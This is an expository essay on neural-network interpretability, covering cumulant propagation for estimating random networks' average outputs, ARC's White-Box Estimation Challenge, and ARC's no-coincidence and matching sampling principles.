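The essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* instead attributes the difficulty of reading large networks to the range of data they train on. A model forms internal representations that suit its training data. Image models develop detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. A language model trains on text about almost everything, so its representations have to cover almost everything too. The essay predicts that any other kind of model that matched GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, at predicting text would be just as hard to interpret at first, even if it didn't use matrices of weights.

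If that is right, a large network should have many understandable parts, but far too many parts overall for anyone to explain quickly. The essay cites some successes with individual parts, such as a neuron that responds to Pokémon and an edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but acknowledges that the vast majority of weights in large models remain unexplained. Wolfram would expect those weights not to contain the kind of mechanism people look for, so the two views lead to different predictions about what further work will find.

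*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* argues from the study of brains that designs which are both capable and fairly interpretable must be easy to find. It compares neuroscience to studying alien AI systems with 1960s technology, at most ten electrodes per system, and no way to copy or pause them. Most people would expect little progress under those limits, yet in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found regions of rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward, and the same kind of stimulation has since worked in every vertebrate tested. Evolution never selected brains for being easy to interpret, so the essay argues that engineers who aim for capable, interpretable designs should do better than evolution did.

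This essay uses a generous definition of "interpretable", which includes being able to change a system's internal state with predictable effects. Finding a reward region meets that definition, even though it doesn't show how the brain makes decisions. The essay also acknowledges that publication bias may make the results look better than they are. It suggests that brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks because their connections are sparser. *The limited upside of interpretability* draws the opposite lesson from the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate a brain in detail for $1.6 billion and, according to the essay, made only marginal progress. Both can be right, since locating a function is much easier than modelling the whole mechanism.

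In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give a more formal argument for shared structure. They compare two networks that solve the same hard task with as few units as possible. Suppose that in two neighbouring layers, a linear formula (with a constant added) converts the activity of one network into that of the other. Such a formula could in principle mix all the units, but they prove that the individual units must match one to one, apart from rescaling. With ReLU, each unit that the task uses puts a crease in the next layer's activity, and a linear formula cannot remove or move a crease. They also prove that, under similar conditions, a match in the final layer forces a match in all the earlier ones.

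The guarantee weakens when a layer has more units than the task requires. If the task requires at least m units and the layer has d, the theorem guarantees a match for at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units. For a task that requires 90 units, that is 90% of a layer of 100 but only 9% of a layer of 1,000. Practical networks are often much larger than their tasks require. The theorem also assumes the linear match rather than proving it.

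Two networks can also give the same outputs and both be unreadable. For example, there are only two smallest AND and XOR arrays that compute Rule 30's function, and Wolfram could not see how either works. A hard task may therefore have few solutions, none of them easy to understand.

Networks can also predict how a domain behaves without learning its underlying laws. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer trained on simulated orbits that could predict planets' movements but had not learned the laws governing them. A model needs to learn only the structure that its training rewards, which may differ from the structure scientists would look for.

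### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network contains an understandable circuit, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study this problem for multilayer perceptrons. Their questions concern the neurons inside the network, whereas those Barceló and colleagues studied concern its inputs. One question is whether, for a given network and input, some set of at most u neurons gives the same output when all the other neurons are removed. A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, which is too many to check one by one.

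They prove that this problem is NP-complete. If the smaller circuit has to agree with the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that most researchers believe is harder. Using a shallow network or accepting a circuit close to the smallest possible size does not help in general. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can solve all cases of these problems.

Some weaker questions can be answered quickly. One is to find a set of neurons that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal changes it. We can find such a set by deleting neurons one at a time until the output first changes. The set is the neurons that remained just before the last deletion, and the last neuron deleted is the critical one. The set may contain many neurons that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery.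 A popular method removes one component at a time if doing so has little effect, which works well for finding these looser circuits but not the smallest ones.

Like the results of Barceló and colleagues, these proofs concern the worst networks and provide little evidence about typical ones. Nothing suggests that training or random initialisation would often produce the puzzle-encoding weights that such proofs rely on. Software also routinely solves very large practical cases of the best-known NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the search for a circuit that works on a single input can be translated into this problem, so the same software might help find such circuits.

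They also rule out fast methods that fail in only a small number of cases. The number of possible cases grows exponentially with their size, while the number of failures that counts as "small" grows much more slowly. The result is therefore compatible with a fast method that fails on only one network in a billion, so it doesn't show that typical networks are hard to predict.

Adolfi and colleagues defend their focus on the worst case by arguing that too little is known about real networks to assume anything more favourable. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often give conflicting results or find circuits that fail on new inputs. Those failures are better evidence about trained networks than the proofs are, though they may be due to the methods as much as to the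 networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to find circuits with provable guarantees.

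## Predicting a random network's average output from its weights

Wu and colleagues proved a result for random weights that concerns typical networks, unlike the proofs about circuit discovery. Given the weights of one wide random multilayer perceptron, their algorithm estimates the network's average output without running the network on any input. If the network is wide enough, the algorithm takes fewer operations than sampling inputs to reach the same accuracy. This makes it a rare worked-out example of a mechanistic estimate.

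### The task

The network has L hidden layers of width n, no biases, and random weights with variance 2/n. Each number in the input is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average of each output over these inputs for a given set of weights.

Always guessing zero would predict the average poorly, because in a wide network with one hidden layer, an output's average is typically about 0.8 above or below zero. The output's standard deviation across inputs is about 1.2.

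Estimating the average by sampling inputs takes on the order of 1/ε² runs of the network for an error of about ε. Each run takes on the order of n² operations if the depth is fixed, so the total is on the order of n²/ε². Wu and colleagues aimed to find a method that takes fewer operations.

### One hidden layer by hand

With one hidden layer, we can calculate the answer exactly. A hidden unit's pre-activation is its weighted sum before ReLU. Because the inputs follow bell curves centred on zero, so does the pre-activation. Its standard deviation σ is the square root of the sum of the unit's squared weights. After ReLU, the average is

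∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.399σ.

The next layer computes weighted sums of these outputs, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. So we pass the averages through the next layer's weights.

For example, a network might have two inputs and two hidden units with incoming weights (3, 4) and (5, −12). The pre-activations then have standard deviations of 5 and 13, so the units' average outputs are about 1.99 and 5.19. If the network's output is twice the first unit minus the second, its average is (2 × 5 − 13)/√(2π), or about −1.20. The output has a standard deviation of about 10.9, so estimating the average to within about 0.01 by sampling would take roughly 1.2 million runs.

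A second hidden layer makes the problem harder. Suppose the same weighted sum feeds into another ReLU unit. The average after ReLU depends on the whole distribution of the sum, which no longer follows a bell curve. If it did, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average after ReLU would be

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. For our sum, this formula gives 3.78, but the exact answer is 3.40, so the bell-curve approximation is 11% too high.

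The approximation is poor because the sum has only two terms. In a network of width 256, each pre-activation is a sum of 256 terms, and by the central limit theorem the distribution of such a sum is usually close to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues start from the bell-curve approximation and correct for the small departures from it.

### Cumulants

The corrections use cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulant of a unit is its mean. The second-order cumulants are the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much two units rise and fall together. The third-order cumulant of a single unit measures how lopsided its distribution is, and combinations of two or three different units also have third-order cumulants. Higher orders describe finer details.

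A bell curve's cumulants are all zero from the third order up. The pre-activations in a wide random network nearly follow a bell curve, so their higher cumulants are small, and a few low-order cumulants describe them well.

The method, called cumulant propagation, carries these numbers through the network one layer at a time. ARC introduced the general idea in 2022, but found the details that make it accurate only after it set out to beat sampling.

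### Through the weights and through ReLU

Covariance propagation, the version that stops at the second order, shows how the method works. It starts with the input's mean, which is zero, and its covariance matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It then handles each layer in two steps.

1. **Multiplying by the weights.** If μ is the list of means, Σ the table of covariances and W the table of weights, the new means are Wμ and the new covariances are WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. This step adds no error.
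2. **Applying ReLU.** For each unit, the algorithm calculates the mean and variance after ReLU as if the pre-activation followed a bell curve. For each pair of different units, it multiplies the covariance by the probability that the first unit's pre-activation is positive and by the same probability for the second.

After the last set of weights, the list of means is the estimate.

The rule for pairs comes from the Hermite expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of polynomials chosen to suit a particular bell curve. For a standard bell curve, the expansion of ReLU begins

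ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

The constant is the average we calculated by hand. If two pre-activations have variance 1 and correlation r, their covariance after ReLU is

0.25r + 0.080r² + 0.007r⁴ + …

Keeping only the first term multiplies the covariance by ½ × ½, because each pre-activation is positive half the time. In random networks of width n, the correlation between two different units is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256. The first term then gives about 98% of the total.

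A unit's correlation with itself is 1, however, so the shortcut is inaccurate for variances. The first term gives 0.25, which is 27% below the true value of 0.341, and this error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues avoid it by calculating variances directly and using the shortcut only for pairs of different units. They handle all higher-order cumulants with repeated units in a similar way. When they removed this correction and a related one for odd orders, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

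### Where to stop

The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulants to track. A higher K makes the estimate more accurate in a wide network, but the tables of cumulants grow quickly.

| Highest order, K | Newly tracked | Entries in the largest table at width 256 | Mean squared error falls as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mean of each unit, plus the average variance | 256 | 1/n |
| 2 | The covariance of each pair | 65,536 | 1/n² |
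| 3 | Third-order cumulants | 16.8 million | 1/n³ |
| 4 | Fourth-order cumulants | 4.3 billion | 1/n⁴ |

Passing a table of order K through the weights takes on the order of n^(K+1) operations. For a network with four hidden layers of width 256, covariance propagation takes about as much computation as 700 runs of the network.

From the third order up, the largest table has a pattern that lets the program store it in factorised form, with about n^(K−1) numbers instead of n^K. This reduces the computation by a factor proportional to n without changing the answer. Without this reduction, cumulant propagation would only match sampling in the theorems below.

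### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems for networks with a fixed number of layers. In the first, the basic method takes on the order of n²/ε² operations to reach a target error ε, the same as sampling. In the second, the factorised method takes on the order of n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer, provided ε² is no larger than about 1/n². Both theorems require that ε shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

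The theorems assume that the activation function is a polynomial, which ReLU is not. Wu and colleagues believe that the proofs can be extended to other activation functions with more work. The theorems also ignore constant factors, so they don't show how wide a network must be before the method has an advantage.

The guarantee applies to the error averaged over random weights, so it concerns typical networks drawn from that distribution. The method may still fail on a few of them. If the mean squared error is ε², at most one random network in a hundred can have a squared error above 100ε².

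### Measurements on ReLU networks

The proofs leave a gap for ReLU networks, so Wu and colleagues ran experiments. They tested networks 4 to 256 neurons wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five random seeds to draw the weights. As the ground truth, they used each network's average output over about 17 billion random inputs.

At width 256, the factorised methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In the best cases with four hidden layers, they needed less than a hundredth of the operations to match sampling's error. Results for tanh and for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, were similar.

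Choosing inputs that are spread more evenly than random ones gives a stronger baseline than plain sampling. Wu and colleagues tried one such scheme, and it improved on plain sampling by a factor of one to ten, so cumulant propagation still had a clear advantage in the shallower networks.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the methods often do worse than sampling, because the program spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it carries out inefficiently. Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix most of this inefficiency.

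They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, adjusting the small network's weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that sampling errors are random and partly cancel over many steps, while errors in a mechanistic estimate can keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

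### Rare events

The advantage over sampling can be even larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 if the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the pre-activation exceeds 3.

They compared third-order cumulant propagation with sampling on the same budget, which allowed 5,695 sampling runs. For probabilities well below 1 in 5,695, sampling usually produces no crossings. When it does produce one, its estimate is far too high, so its mean squared error is worse than that of always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. It stayed more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. Below that, no method did much better than guessing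 zero.

Third-order cumulants matter here because a slight skew can greatly change the probability of values far from the mean. For a pre-activation with mean zero, a skewness of 0.1 barely changes the average after ReLU, but it raises the chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the mean from about 3 to about 9 in ten million. This is why a method that estimated the mean and variance by sampling, then assumed a normal distribution, did much worse than cumulant propagation.

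The experiment covers only one kind of rare event, a single number crossing a fixed threshold in a random network. This is much simpler than a trained system failing in an unusual situation.

### An average without an explanation of the parts

The estimate contains no features or circuits. In the small example, the two hidden units' averages depend only on the lengths of their weight vectors, 5 and 13. Replacing (3, 4) with (4, 3) or (0, 5) would change which inputs the unit responds to but not its average. For deeper layers, the algorithm uses more information about the weights, but it still produces only means, covariances and higher cumulants, and doesn't identify what any unit responds to.

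The method also needs inputs whose distribution has a simple formula. Photographs and sentences have no known formula of this kind, and Wu and colleagues list handling input distributions known only through examples as an open problem. Training can also make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method designed for random weights would ignore them.

### Errors that build up with depth

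Sampling is equally accurate in deep and shallow networks if their outputs vary by about the same amount, but the error of cumulant propagation grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L layers of width n, the mean squared error of the Kth-order method is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where the constant depends only on K. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply the bound for the third-order method by eight. In their measurements at width 256, the error grew at roughly this rate in the deeper networks.

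A ReLU network with weights of variance 2/n is on the border between the ordered and chaotic phases. According to a contest participant's analysis, an error in the estimated means therefore neither shrinks nor grows as it passes through a layer. Each layer also adds its own error, so the errors accumulate in a network with dozens of layers.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a public contest in May 2026 to find better methods for deep networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledged that ARC's own methods "break down as the depth grows". ARC still strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but contestants could use any method, including sampling.

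The contest's host, AIcrowd, gives each entry the weights of many random ReLU networks and a fixed budget of operations per network. The score is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget used, and lower scores are better. The multiplier has a minimum so that inaccurate methods cannot win by using very little compute.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth divided by width | Approximate runs the budget would pay for |
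|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 32,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 65,000 |

Contrary to ARC's expectation, the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance.

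*A technique census of Phase 1*, a summary posted on the contest's forum in August 2026, covers the methods contestants chose to publish. Its author compiled it with a language model's help and warns that the sample is heavily selected, since contestants competing for the score prizes had reason to keep their methods secret. The scores also come from the public test networks, whereas the final ranking uses new ones.

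According to the census, one team found that the third-order method's gain, apparently over the second-order method, fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the method also became unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Another participant got about the same improvement as the third-order method by multiplying the second-order estimate by 0.992, which cut the mean squared error by about two thirds with 1/500 of the third-order method's compute. Nobody has derived 0.992 from the equations, so this regularity in the second-order method's error remains unexplained.

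### What worked better in deep networks

Some successful entries improved ordinary sampling by spreading the inputs more evenly. In the census, one scheme based on a regular lattice reduced the error by a factor of 1.73 for the same number of operations. Others saved operations by quickly estimating each unit's mean and standard deviation. If a unit's mean is more than three standard deviations below zero, its output is almost always zero and the program can skip it. If the mean is that far above zero, ReLU almost never changes the value, so the program can treat the unit as linear. The program then concentrates its sampling on the remaining units.

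Another group of entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set of well-spread directions. This works because multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A program can therefore account for the input's length exactly and average only over its direction. Several teams independently arrived at the same 66,048 directions. These come from 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, with two opposite directions per axis. Any two axes from different sets meet at about 86.4°.

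skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports a score 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference with this approach. Part of that advantage comes from using less of the budget. The mean squared error alone was about 2.7 times lower.

These directions don't depend on the network's weights. The update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes a proof by the participant Kellen Heraty that they are almost the best possible fixed set of their size, at least for an idealised network of infinite width. By the proof's measure of error, no fixed set of at most 66,048 directions, combined using non-negative weights, could improve on them by more than about 0.02%. Any large further gain would have to come from calculations that need less compute, negative weights, or directions adapted to the particular network.

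Cumulant methods also improved during the contest. One team kept the third-order method and replaced the huge table of fourth-order cumulants with a compressed version. In the last of 32 layers, the mean squared error was 77% lower than the third-order method's and 48% lower than the fourth-order method's, with about 1/200 of the latter's computation. The error was still almost eight times that of the well-spread directions.

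Some of the best published entries combined sampling with mechanistic estimation. The program samples inputs and compares the sampled averages in an early or middle layer with a mechanistic estimate of the same averages. If the sampled averages are too high, the program corrects the final answer accordingly. One team used this to reduce the error of the well-spread directions by a further 18%. The correction only helps if the mechanistic estimate is accurate, so the teams applied it before too much error had built up.

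The contest's budget also favoured sampling. jamesrahenry compared a simple mechanistic method with sampling, giving each the same amount of compute. At width 256, this allowed only about 512 runs, and the two methods were about equally accurate at 32 layers. Sampling was the more accurate method before 24 layers at width 64, but not until at least 48 layers at width 1,024. The Phase 1 budget allowed about 65,000 runs, which makes sampling's squared error more than 100 times smaller than with 512 runs, whereas extra compute doesn't make a mechanistic method of fixed order more accurate.

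The accuracy of the best methods is still uncertain. In August, the organisers' rescoring removed two entries from the top of the public ranking. No published method could explain their accuracy. The new leader's mean squared error was about a fifth of that of the well-spread directions, but its author had not published the method. The contest has shown that sampling-based methods beat the known cumulant methods in narrow, deep networks, but not that they are the best possible.

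### The second phase

The depth-to-width ratio in Phase 2 was 1/64, the same as in Wu and colleagues' networks with four hidden layers of width 256. If their conjecture about depth is right, cumulant propagation should do much better in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. AIcrowd still expected 16 layers to be a challenge.

An entry from the first weeks of the phase suggests that both approaches are useful in these networks. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a weighted average of two estimates, 75% from covariance propagation with an adjustment and 25% from sampling. On 100 public networks, this average scored about 25% better than its baseline while using 9% of the budget, according to the participant's own report.

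Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant's forum post said the winners would be announced on 15 November. As of early December, AIcrowd does not appear to have published final results for either phase. The prizes for scores and for ideas may go to different kinds of method, because Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

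### Cases that are still open

The theorems apply when the depth is fixed and the width grows. When ARC published them in May 2026, it did not know how to match sampling if the depth grows in proportion to the width. Wu and colleagues also left open the case where the width is fixed and the allowed error keeps shrinking. The contest entries give evidence only about particular sizes, so they don't settle either question.

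Random recurrent networks were another open case, and no solution seems to have appeared since. They are harder to analyse because they apply the same weights at every step, so a step's input already depends on the weights it is multiplied by. In a multilayer perceptron, each layer has its own random weights, which are independent of everything the earlier layers computed.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can match sampling for any computation with random inputs, not only for random networks. For trained networks, the method may also use a record of the training. Wu and colleagues call the idea bold. If it is true, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

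ARC had also made a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic method can always do strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always keeps the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports methods that achieve this for several problems. One of these problems is finding the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operators, which amounts to a deep network without activation functions, and the method for it works even in the worst case. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires only that some method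 do as well as sampling.

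## Whether every regularity in a network has a short explanation

ARC is confident in the matching sampling principle because it believes more generally that mathematical behaviour very unlikely to occur by chance has a structural reason. A trained network makes far fewer errors than a random one, so if ARC is right, something in the trained network's weights must account for the difference.

### The no-coincidence principle

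The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's "no-coincidence principle", which the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) tries to make precise. For example, mathematicians widely believe, but have not proved, that all ten digits are equally common in the decimal expansion of π. Suppose that 11% of the first million digits were 3s. A million random digits would include about 100,000 3s, with a standard deviation of 300, so 110,000 would be more than 30 standard deviations too many. According to Gowers, such an outrageous coincidence must have a reason.

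The reason can be an informal argument rather than a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have an informal argument for why this happens, but when ARC wrote about it, no one could prove it without assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. ARC calls such informal reasoning a heuristic argument.

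The principle also differs from expecting a pattern to continue. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, someone reasoning from experience would expect about 11% in the next million too. Gowers's principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which might apply just to the first million digits.

### A version for circuits

In 2023, ARC formulated a version of the claim that every regularity has a short explanation, one that someone could in principle prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate gives a different output for each input, so no information is lost. A circuit C takes in 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

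With n = 20, there are 2⁴⁰ inputs that end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of all possible strings, each of these inputs would have a chance of one in 2²⁰ of producing an output that ends in 20 zeros. We would expect about a million such outputs, and the probability of none at all is roughly

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n),

or about one in 10^455,000. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, each with three inputs and three outputs. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this kind, so we would not expect even one of them to have property P by luck. Yet some circuits do have it. One example simply flips every digit, which turns the final zeros into ones.

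The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that a short text can point out. More exactly, there is an algorithm V, the verifier, that receives a circuit C and a string of advice π. Its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the circuit's size, and it meets two conditions:

- If C has property P, there is some advice π that makes V accept, and its length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
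- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

### Why the verifier may make mistakes

V only has to recognise structure that could give a circuit property P, not prove that the circuit has it, and it may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. For example, a circuit might leave its first n digits alone and thoroughly scramble the other 2n. By the earlier calculation, such a circuit has about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of having property P. V has to accept every such circuit that has the property, and if nothing else distinguishes these circuits from the rest, it will also accept some that don't.

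A verifier V that made no mistakes would be much more surprising. One input is enough to show that a circuit lacks property P, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every circuit that has it. Such a verifier would imply that NP = coNP, which means that whenever the "yes" answers to a problem have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, the "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists doubt this, and so do ARC's researchers.

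Any ordinary circuit D with n inputs and one output can be turned into a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n digits, x, y and z. The reversible circuit leaves z unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every digit of z otherwise. If z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The reversible circuit therefore has property P exactly when D never outputs 1, so short proofs of property P would also give short proofs that a logical formula can never be true.

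Allowing V a 1% error rate makes its task easier because most random objects look random. In a very long string of coin tosses, the share of heads is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%. Similarly, V could begin by counting the gates of each type and accept any circuit with unusual proportions as possibly structured.

### Earlier versions

ARC tried several simpler settings before choosing reversible circuits.

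| Object | Coincidence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A graph with three groups of points | Far more triangles than expected | The principle is true, but the setting is too simple to be informative |
| A circuit with n inputs and one output | The output is always 1 | Many random circuits do this anyway, and V can just test a few inputs |
| A circuit with 2n inputs and n outputs | The output is never all zeros | Random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions |

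The triangle case has been proved. If there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability 1%, the graph will have about a million triangles, give or take 2,000. For large enough graphs of this type, a verifier can recognise any that have vastly more triangles than expected, using advice no longer than a constant times the list of edges. The verifier must run in time proportional to the length of that list, because with more time it could count the triangles itself. According to the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers.

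### Evidence for and against the conjecture

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the version for reversible circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* gives a partial result. It shows that, under an extra assumption, a verifier that errs on 1% of random circuits can be turned into one with any smaller error rate above zero, though the new verifier's running time may grow exponentially as the error rate shrinks. The assumption concerns how often random circuits keep certain properties when one problem is translated into another. An ARC researcher replied that he didn't see why it should hold.

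The same essay points out that refuting the conjecture would be very hard. If NP = coNP, an infallible verifier exists and the conjecture is true. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem. A proof may be no easier to find. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle the conjecture even if it is true, because they probably can't rule out a circuit that has property P by chance.

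The experimental evidence is limited to small circuits. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that when the team drew small circuits at random from those with property P, the structure responsible for P was obvious at a glance. He acknowledges that larger circuits could be different. According to a reply from ARC in the same discussion, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The researcher behind the amplification result also leans that way.

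Even a proof of the conjecture would cover circuits rather than neural networks. One commenter proposed a version for transformers, where the coincidence is that a transformer predicts text from some random process unusually well. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture. Still, the Alignment Research Center wrote that if the conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and might change its research direction.

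### Facts that are true for no reason

Several commenters rejected the principle itself. One, drawing on Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, argued that most true statements about simple programs have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and its true". For instance, a cellular automaton might die out after exactly 100 steps with no further explanation.

Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, replied that such facts need no explanation if they turn up about as often as chance predicts. Ten binary digits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of showing some pattern, about ten will show it, and ARC does not claim that there is an explanation for those ten. It expects one only when a coincidence is too unlikely to result from selecting among that many possibilities.

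This reply also makes sense of Wolfram's trained arrays. If one random array in a thousand produced a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps, a search through a few thousand arrays would find one, and there might be no deeper reason why it worked. But no feasible number of random draws would produce a language model's success. That came from a very long series of small selections, and ARC wants to explain what they produced.

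Another objection uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements have short proofs in one formal system but only extremely long ones in another. ARC answered that its verifier does not have to treat the advice as a proof. The objector replied that any system of heuristic arguments would also have blind spots. The exchange did not settle the matter, but even if such blind spots exist, they might not affect circuits with property P.

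### The matching sampling principle

To apply the idea to neural networks, ARC considers the average output of a network over random inputs. Its first attempt at stating the matching sampling principle is as follows. For every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ. Given θ, π and any tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three requirements:

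1. It takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² runs.
3. It is mechanistic.

This version doesn't work, because the explanation could just contain the answer. If a network's average output is 0.37, π can be that number and G can output it. The estimate would then be perfect without π explaining why the network has that average.

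ARC's repair is to split the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The explanation is written first, and only then is c drawn at random. The estimator must predict the average output over x for that particular context, with an error that satisfies

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

Here M(c, x) is the network's output, and E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and random remainders.

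If the context has 50 binary digits, there are about 10¹⁵ contexts, each with its own average. An explanation of a network with a million weights can hold only a few million numbers, too few to list every average. It has to include information about the network that helps with many contexts at once. A list would still fit if there were only a few contexts, so the repair works only when there are many.

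The requirement applies to the average over contexts because some contexts may be impossibly hard. A network could treat c as a program and run it. The explanation can't depend on c, so it would give G no help with a program designed to make G fail.

Random networks are a special case in which the weights are the context, so there is nothing fixed to explain and the explanation can be empty. Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation to establish the principle for wide random networks of fixed depth, under the conditions described earlier.

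### A circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs

ARC illustrates the principle with a circuit that has 100 input bits and one output bit. A simple calculation suggests that the output is 1 for half of all inputs, but the true share is 49%. Sampling 10,000 random inputs gives a standard error of half a percentage point, which is usually enough to detect the difference. A mechanistic estimator has to find the difference without sampling.

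If all 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin tosses, the share of 1s would typically be within a trillionth of a percentage point of 50%. A gap of a whole point therefore needs a reason. One possibility is that several gates share an input. For instance, the formula

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃)

is true for one input in eight. A calculation that treats the two brackets as independent gives one in sixteen, because it overlooks that x₂ appears in both. Once the explanation points this out, G can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

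Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output. The circuit then has just 1,024 cases, and 49% of them is about 502. Coin tosses would give 512 on average, with a standard deviation of 16, so 502 is unremarkable. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but it need not include a reason for the 49%. G can get the exact answer by running the circuit once for each case.

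With time for only 512 runs, G can check half the cases and count each of the others as one half. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because this advantage is modest, ARC aims only to match sampling in general. ARC expects a much larger advantage for networks with a lot of structure, which trained networks presumably have.

### From random networks to trained ones

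Because an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle includes a procedure for finding one. A training program turns a random seed into weights. An explaining program uses the same seed to produce an explanation, in at most a constant multiple of the time that training takes. The estimator must match sampling on average over both seeds and contexts.

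ARC imagines E running alongside gradient descent and recording each piece of structure as it appears in the weights. These records are the extra "advice" that the estimator receives. If E takes as long as T, the total computation is twice that of training alone.

The training run can also provide information that is very hard to recover from the finished weights. Suppose T draws a million functions whose outputs look like coin tosses and keeps the one with the highest average. That average will be nearly five standard deviations above the expected value, though nothing in the function's structure causes this. E's advice can include the fact that T selected the function for its high average, but G cannot quickly check this. ARC accepts this limitation because the principle guarantees accuracy over typical training runs whether or not G can verify the advice.

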